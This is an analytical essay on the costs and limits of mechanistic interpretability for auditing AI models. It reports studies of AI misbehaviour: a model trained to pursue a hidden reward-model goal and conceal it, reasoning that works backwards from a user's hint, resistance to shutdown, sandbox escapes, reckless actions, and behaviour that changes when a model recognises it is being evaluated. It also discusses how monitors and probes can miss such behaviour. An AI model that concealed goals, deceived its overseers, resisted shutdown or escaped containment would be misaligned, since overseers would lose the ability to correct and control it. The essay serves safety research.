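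Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were used in both the indirect object task and the colour task. The paper describes four of the other seven as used only for indirect objects and three as used only for colours. Someone who had already explained the indirect object circuit would have three new heads to explain for the colour task.

An intervention provided further evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. On these questions, the inhibition heads from the indirect object circuit were active but sent a noisy signal. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the indirect object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

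They picked the two tasks because they expected them to need similar steps, so 78% is probably near the top of the range. They note that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the indirect object circuit. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also reports that, on average, 73% of a task's key heads were the same under two styles of prompt, while unrelated tasks often used different heads.

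Weak evidence suggests that circuits share more components in larger models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models with planted phrases that make them switch to French or German. Of the ten most important heads for each phrase, the two phrases had 3 in common in a 1-billion-parameter model, 5 in an 8-billion one and 6 in a 24-billion one (calculated from the published overlap scores). These results cover one narrow behaviour in three models. Lindsey and colleagues also found that features independent of any particular language were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

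But a shared component saves labour only if it does the same thing each time. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. In circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of the components in a single prompt's circuit recurred on at least half of the task's prompts. However, disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points less than disabling the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks. A block that helps with both addition and science questions may do something different in each, so explaining its role in addition may not explain its role in science questions.

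Li and Subramani got the opposite result with circuits built from single neurons. Disabling a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than disabling another task's, but a median of only 3.9% of the neurons in a prompt's circuit recurred across the task. Features in Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. The parts that recur are therefore too coarse to have a single explanation, while neurons and features, which might have one, rarely recur.

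Some of the apparent sharing may also come from the method used to find the circuits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, while those that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task overlapped by 0.23.

Attention heads can also change roles. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that both the facts a shared head responds to and its effect on later components may change with the task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

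Some circuits recur across models. Merullo and colleagues found every part of GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, and Tigges and colleagues found the same steps across the Pythia models. This gives a researcher a head start on the next model, but it doesn't reduce the number of behaviours to explain in each model, and the researcher still has to check what each part does. Both GPT-2 models have a negative mover head, for example, but the one in GPT-2 Medium lowers only the wrong name's score and contributes more to the right answer than any other head.

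### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

For attribution graphs, reuse depends on whether the same features appear on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". If the model's dictionary had a single feature for saying "during", it would be active on all twelve, but no feature was. Each was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because each represents a different kind of context in which the word can follow.

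The features also became more specific as the dictionary grew, which creates a trade-off in the estimate. A larger dictionary leaves less of the computation in error nodes, which should raise the success rate, but it splits general concepts into narrower ones, so each label is useful on fewer prompts.

Twelve graphs therefore don't fully explain how the model decides to say "during". They would show twelve overlapping sets of features, and a thirteenth prompt could activate features that none of them contained. Each graph also takes the attention patterns and error nodes of its own prompt as given, so an edge in one graph may be absent from another even when both features it connects are active.

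Ameisen and colleagues tried to read connections that hold for every prompt directly from the weights of the replacement model. This worked for arithmetic, where features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. But they found most such connections hard to understand. Many of the weights are interference between features and serve no useful function, and the weights alone leave out effects that pass through attention.

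Grouping related features would recover some of the lost generality. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) tries to automate this step with software that compresses many similar circuits and then collects the features that repeatedly fall in the same group. For circuits that continue a sequence, the software found one group that recognises an opening bracket and another that detects repeated context. The paper's evidence is a few such examples. Lindsey and colleagues measure generality by matching features across prompts, and they treat the result as a lower bound because two different features may belong to one mechanism.

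### A combined estimate

The times that Lindsey and colleagues report give an upper estimate of eight hours for each explained prompt, or four attempts of two hours each. At that rate, a researcher who works 1,800 hours a year would explain 225 prompts, and 100,000 prompts would take about 440 researcher-years. This excludes validation, which would raise the total to about 560 researcher-years if it took two more hours for each explained prompt.

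Each of the other scenarios changes one input, except where noted in the table. They assume that labelling takes half of the two hours, and tracing and grouping take the other half. All the inputs are assumptions, and the totals are calculated from them.

| Scenario | Explanations needed | Hours of human time per attempt | Attempts a person works on per success | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
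| Baseline | 100,000 | 2 | 4 | 444 |
| Circuits 43 times larger, time in proportion | 100,000 | 86 | 4 | 19,100 |
| Three quarters of labels reused | 100,000 | 1.25 | 4 | 278 |
| One explanation covers ten prompts | 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 44 |
| Agents label, people do the rest | 100,000 | 1 | 4 | 222 |
| Agents label, trace and check; a person reviews each success for ten minutes | 100,000 | 0.17 | 1 | 9 |
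| The same, with circuits and review time 43 times larger | 100,000 | 7.2 | 1 | 398 |
| One million explanations | 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 | 4,440 |

The factor of 43 comes from extending the two-point Pythia fit from 1.4 billion parameters to one trillion. That fit counts edges between heads and MLP blocks, while the two hours are for graphs whose nodes are features. Circuit size depends heavily on which units are counted. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so a circuit made of the top 10% has roughly 20 to 120 nodes if the units are heads and MLP blocks, and 23,000 to 35,000 if they are neurons. Haiku is also probably much larger than Pythia-1.4B, in which case the two hours already include part of the growth. The 19,100 years are therefore a stress test of the estimate rather than a forecast.

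The two reuse scenarios differ by more than a factor of six. Reusing labels saves only labelling time, because the researcher must still trace each new graph. Reusing whole explanations removes nine out of ten graphs. The "during" test suggests that whole explanations are hard to reuse with current dictionaries, since prompts with the same answer may share few features.

Similarly, automating the labels alone can at most halve the total under these assumptions. The large saving requires agents that also trace the graph, run the experiments and recognise their own failures, which current agents don't do reliably. Even then, the saving lasts as circuits grow only if a person can review a large circuit as quickly as a small one. If review time grows 43-fold, the total returns to nearly 400 researcher-years.

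### The input that moves the total most

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling any of them doubles the total. They differ in how uncertain they are.

| Input | Range | Largest total divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Number of explanations | 1,000 to 1 million | 1,000 |
| Human time per success | 10 minutes to 8 hours | 48 |
| Circuit size | Unchanged to 43 times larger | 43 |
| Time spent on a failure | A tenth of a success to the same as a success | 3 |
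| Labels reused | Three quarters to none | 1.6 |

The number of explanations has by far the widest range, and it could easily be wider. One million is fewer than the "millions" of circuits Amodei expects. Two million circuits at eight hours each would take about 8,900 researcher-years, even if one graph were enough to explain each. If each circuit needed ten graphs because different prompts activate different features, the total would be about 89,000.

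The range for circuit size leaves out the most extreme fits to the Pythia data. The projections based on the model's layout span an even narrower range, from 11 to 30 times the size of the copying circuit in Pythia-1.4B.

Unlike circuit size, the number of explanations is partly a choice. Explaining why a model gave one strange answer takes one successful graph, which requires eight hours of work on average under the baseline, if the method can explain that answer at all. Explaining a hundred prompts about one behaviour takes 800 hours. The total of thousands of researcher-years is for explaining everything the model does, and under the skills theory most of that labour would go to abilities the model rarely uses.

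Computing costs depend much less on N. In the baseline, explaining 100,000 prompts of 100 tokens each in a trillion-parameter model requires 400,000 graphs, including the failures. Those graphs would take about 1 million H100 hours, and training the hypothetical frontier dictionary would take about 13 million. At $2 an hour, the computing would cost about $28 million. Using agents to explain and test every node would add about $20 million, at $50 for each graph of 55 nodes.

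## Whether auditing a model through its circuits is feasible

Explaining everything a frontier model does could take thousands of researcher-years, but most audits don't need that. An auditor may only want to know why a model produced one suspicious output. A developer may want to check a new model for a list of known risks, such as deception or help with building weapons. The most demanding audits try to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism.

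The table applies the baseline of eight hours per explained prompt to an assumed number of prompts for each purpose. The last column allows seven 40-hour weeks, about how long a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, according to Epoch's 2026 data.

| Purpose of the audit | Prompts to explain | Researcher hours | Researchers needed to finish in seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
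| Explain one suspicious output, with two similar prompts for comparison | 3 | 24 | 1 |
| Check 20 known risks on 50 prompts each | 1,000 | 8,000 | 29 |
| Explain a broad sample of what the model does | 100,000 | 800,000 | 2,857 |

The last row covers only a sample, so even that much work could not show that no dangerous mechanism exists.

### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues tried their method on a model with a planted flaw. Another team, led by Sam Marks at Anthropic, had trained it to seek high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. The training text included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The team trained the model to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them, so it did not reveal its goal when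 asked. It also began to act on listed biases that the team had never trained it to act on, which suggests a general strategy of seeking high scores from reward models.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary of 10 million features for this model. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only in passages about the invented study or its biases. They gave the model 100 short questions and statements, formatted as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, and the feature was active on all 100. Without the dialogue format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem, and one of the biases is about poems.

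The researchers found several related features and built attribution graphs for three biased outputs. The bias features appeared in all three graphs, so the researchers suppressed these features to see whether the outputs changed.

| Request | Biased output | After suppressing the bias features |
|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Adds a rhyme about the poem itself | Probability of the added rhyme falls from about 48% to 12% |
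| List some top law schools | Adds a reminder to call the police or to vote | Reminders to call fall from 42% to 6% of answers, and reminders to vote from 56% to 0% |
| Name the best ingredient for a soup in one word | "Chocolate" | The answer becomes "vegetables" |

The chocolate graph adds to a list of active features by showing how much they contributed to the answer. The bias features contributed only weakly, while features for herbs and other recipe ingredients contributed more. Lindsey and colleagues think training had also given the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate whenever it discusses recipes. An auditor who looked only at the bias features could have removed the hidden goal and left this habit in place.

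Any developer has the resources to produce three such graphs. But the researchers already knew the goal and which outputs to trace. The dictionary also had a clear concept to learn from the invented documents. Lindsey and colleagues list subtler goals, which can't be traced to particular documents, as an open question. The most revealing result, that the model represents reward-model biases in every dialogue, came from counting how often a feature was active, which doesn't require a circuit.

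Auditing is harder when the auditors don't know the flaw. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which a "red team" planted a problem in a model and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also counts Marks's auditing competitions as a success for the field in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025. His reason is that the teams with sparse autoencoders won. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one place in the model from a dictionary of features, but it doesn't provide circuits.

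Lindsey and colleagues also used circuits to check whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to compute cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The attribution graph showed that this number came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the answer. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new number. On an easier problem, the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested.

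Changing the user's answer is a test that requires no access to the model's activations, and it supports the same conclusion as the graph. The graph also shows the route by which the hint affected the number, but not why the model attended to the hint, because the method takes attention patterns as given.

Auditors can sometimes explain a suspicious output without looking inside the model. Palisade Research found that some models resisted being shut down while they worked on maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. Nanda's colleague Sen Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning, which described a shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems. When he told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the resistance disappeared. This approach took far less effort than tracing a circuit, but it depends on the written reasoning being roughly truthful, which it was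 not in the cosine example. Circuits are most useful for explaining single outputs when the auditor has reason to distrust the model's own account and can't settle the matter by varying the prompt.

### Checking for known risks

If a developer can describe a risk and collect examples of it, a probe usually takes fewer resources than a circuit. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and compares it with a threshold. One probe needs about 32,000 FLOP per token in a model with a residual stream 16,000 numbers wide, while running a conventional trillion-parameter model takes about 2 trillion, so a developer can run many probes on every request. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, probes identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when the wording of a request got past the model's usual refusals. In experiments by Nanda's team, probes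 also did this better than more sophisticated methods, including sparse autoencoders.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field published in November, matches methods to safety tasks in much the same way. For finding hidden problems during evaluation, such as planted backdoors or misaligned values, it recommends behavioural tests, probes and automated auditing by language models, without mentioning circuit discovery. The two tasks for which it recommends circuit discovery are monitoring a model while it runs and testing whether its stated reasoning matches its computation.

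Their example of monitoring is a model that someone has tricked into explaining how to make a bomb. For each token, software finds the circuit behind the model's next word, and a second model reads it. If features for explosives activate features for particular chemicals, the system stops the output and sends it to a person for review. This design is hypothetical. If it used attribution graphs, a 500-token answer would need 500 of them, which would take 1,300 H100 hours at the earlier estimate of 2.6 H100 hours per graph for a 100-token prompt. Faster gradient methods would cut this greatly, but the monitor would still need much more compute than a probe, and people would still have to review false alarms.

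The case for circuits rests on the weaknesses of probes. A probe learns from examples, and the clearest examples of deception come from models that researchers have trained or prompted to deceive. Deception that arises by itself may differ from these examples. Barez and colleagues also warn that monitoring tools can fail without visible signs when inputs differ from those used to build them. A probe, like a feature label, shows that information is present in the activations but not whether the model uses it.

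Circuits have a similar problem with unfamiliar inputs, though. The twelve prompts that end in "during" shared no single feature for that word, so 50 explained prompts about deception may not show how the model would deceive someone on the 51st. If new prompts keep activating new features, 1,000 prompts are too few for 20 risks, and the cost in the table is too low.

### Ruling out a dangerous mechanism

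Showing that something is absent requires a method that would have found it if it were there. Lindsey and colleagues say their method doesn't meet this standard. They think there is a significant chance that a search would miss problems, so a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) could treat a search that finds none as only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

A short calculation shows how modest. Suppose an auditor thinks that there is a probability p that the model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that the audit would find such a mechanism with probability d. If the audit finds nothing and never raises a false alarm, the probability that the mechanism exists is

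p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw and an audit would detect that flaw 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 7.2%. If the audit would detect it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 1.1%. The value of a clean result therefore depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which nobody can measure for a real model because that would require knowing which mechanisms the audit missed. Auditors can estimate the rate by planting flaws, but the estimate only applies to flaws that resemble the planted ones.

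Looking at more prompts raises d only if the misses are independent. If each prompt had a 25% chance of exposing the mechanism, ten independent prompts would expose it 94% of the time. But if the crucial step lies among the error nodes, the tenth graph will omit it for the same reason as the first.

Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no deception circuit, though one may lie in the other 70%. They also point out that researchers currently cannot measure what share of the computation they have examined. They want auditors to describe exactly what they searched, for example by reporting that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of nodes and edges with the highest attribution scores.

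Even a complete search of the replacement model would not establish that the original is free of deception, because the two may compute their outputs differently. The original may also have a backup route that activates only after someone removes the main one, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. The proofs about circuit search also mean that auditors can't expect a general guarantee of finding the smallest circuit, let alone every circuit.

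The search could also get harder over time. Barez and colleagues suggest that capable models may learn to encode information in ways that are hard to analyze if developers use interpretability tools on them or publish the methods. This is speculative, but it means a value of d estimated on today's models may not hold for later ones.

### How far interpretability can go

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei argued for a reliable scan of AI models, an "MRI for AI" with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. His best argument is that questioning a model can't reliably expose deception, because a deceptive model would give false answers. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He gave Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet strongly that such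 a scan would exist within five to ten years.

He wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those numbers, researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts. He also argued that understanding doesn't have to be complete to be useful, since each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. Detecting most problems is a much weaker aim than proving that none exist. It probably doesn't require explaining every circuit, but it does require a high d across many kinds of problem. Barez and colleagues found in November 2026 that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained and are hard to scale to frontier models, which makes the 2027 goal look ambitious.

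Amodei has since put more weight on slowing down. According to the HuffPost Greece article *Anthropic*, he announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to protect its model weights better and raise its alignment standards. The company would also move dozens of employees from developing models to cybersecurity, monitoring and other safeguards.

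Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* a month after Amodei's essay appeared. They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and a person can hold only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Any explanation short enough to read must therefore leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

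The argument is strong against trying to rule out every dangerous mechanism. Even 100,000 explanations of a kilobyte each would total 100 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of a terabyte. File size is a crude measure of complexity, but this comparison makes it hard to believe that the explanations would cover everything the model can do. The argument is much weaker against explaining one output. The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin can be described in one sentence and passed several tests, although the rest of the model remains unexplained.

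Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's record, describing the Chinchilla study as a months-long effort whose explanation worked less well after a small change in the task. Attribution graphs take hours instead of months, but most attempts still give no satisfying explanation, so they answer only part of this criticism. The essay opens by stating that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, but its later discussion concerns only sparse autoencoders, and Nanda was still leading a team in the field that July.

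They propose working from the top down instead. Representation engineering, an approach that Hendrycks helped develop, looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. This suits known risks, because researchers can say what they are looking for. It doesn't solve the problem of unknown mechanisms, since a search for honesty won't reveal a danger that nobody thought to look for.

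Nanda's position lies between the other two. He once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully, but now expects neither that nor a robust guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. He told Wiblin that he still wants interpretability to be "mediumly" reliable at finding deceptive AI, because no other approach can offer a guarantee either. Developers would combine several imperfect safeguards so that one might catch what another misses. Wiblin objected that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could lie in the remaining 10%. Nanda agrees that nothing can rule this out and sees it as a reason to use several methods. Barez and colleagues now list a similar outlook, which they call pragmatic interpretability, among the field's six main research orientations.

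The three positions conflict less than they seem to once the purpose of the audit is clear. None of them implies that present methods can rule out every dangerous mechanism, and the evidence from planted flaws supports using the tools to investigate particular problems. The dispute is about the case in between, a broad check for known risks, and whether circuits do that better than probes, representation engineering or behavioural tests. Barez and colleagues cite a discouraging result in which AI auditing agents given current mechanistic tools did not clearly outperform agents working only from the models' behaviour.

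### The time between releases

In seven weeks, or 280 working hours, one researcher could explain 35 prompts at eight hours each, or 28 if validation adds two hours per prompt. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on reverse engineering models. Together they could explain 3,500 to 7,000 of a single model's prompts in seven weeks, at eight hours each. That would cover the list of 20 risks several times over, but no developer can call on the whole field.

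Releases can also follow one another more quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, three weeks later. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) seven weeks after that, on 9 November. A team that audited each model in turn would have had 120 hours per researcher in the first gap, enough for each to explain 15 prompts.

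Training the dictionary is a separate bottleneck. Even with 10,000 H100s, the hypothetical frontier dictionary would take eight weeks to train, longer than the seven weeks a model typically spends at the top. Barez and colleagues call it intractable to extend cross-layer transcoders to frontier models. That may be too strong for a large developer, which could use more chips or start before the model finishes training. A dictionary from the previous version might also fit an updated model reasonably well, but someone would have to measure how much error it adds before relying on it.

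Developers could instead allow more time. The six weeks by which Anthropic postponed its next training run would let each researcher explain 30 more prompts, though Anthropic gave a different reason for the delay. AI agents could help much more. If a researcher only had to spend ten minutes reviewing each of the agents' successful explanations, they could cover 1,680 in seven weeks, more than the 1,000 in the list of known risks, but current agents aren't reliable enough for this.

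### What developers checked in 2026

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing the tests it ran before release. The most informative published example of an internal check from 2026 concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass any behavioural evaluation it recognised. According to the technology website All Things How, fewer than 1% of the transcripts in Anthropic's baseline behavioural audit of a model mentioned evaluation. The model appears to be Claude Opus 4.7, released in April. But when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated, its deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said the finding needed more work and released the model without fully resolving it.

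This experiment suppresses a representation and measures what the model then does. It needs features or directions in the activations but no circuit, because it doesn't trace how the model recognises a test or how that recognition affects its answers. Anthropic also had a near-final draft of the assessment reviewed by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which noted that the team had worked under time pressure.

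The system card for Claude Mythos 5 also reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. The card's summary doesn't specify the method. A feature or probe for wrongdoing that is active during the action could support this claim, although it wouldn't show that the representation affected what the model did.

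In September that year, Anthropic raised its overall assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, it kept the same rating for Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the fullest public argument about unknown dangers, says that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is very unlikely. It bases this on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how the company trained the models in question, and an assessment of their alignment. This argument does not rest on researchers having mapped the models' mechanisms. The report treats misalignment that appears only in particular contexts separately, and acknowledges that some forms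 of it may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

The November release relied on the same mixture of evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research. In one behavioural test, Anthropic gave the model more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

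That drop is hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 and its companion Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the improvement could come from the models recognising the test. Repeating the sandbox tasks with the models' representations of evaluation suppressed, as Anthropic did in its deception tests earlier in the year, would help show how much.
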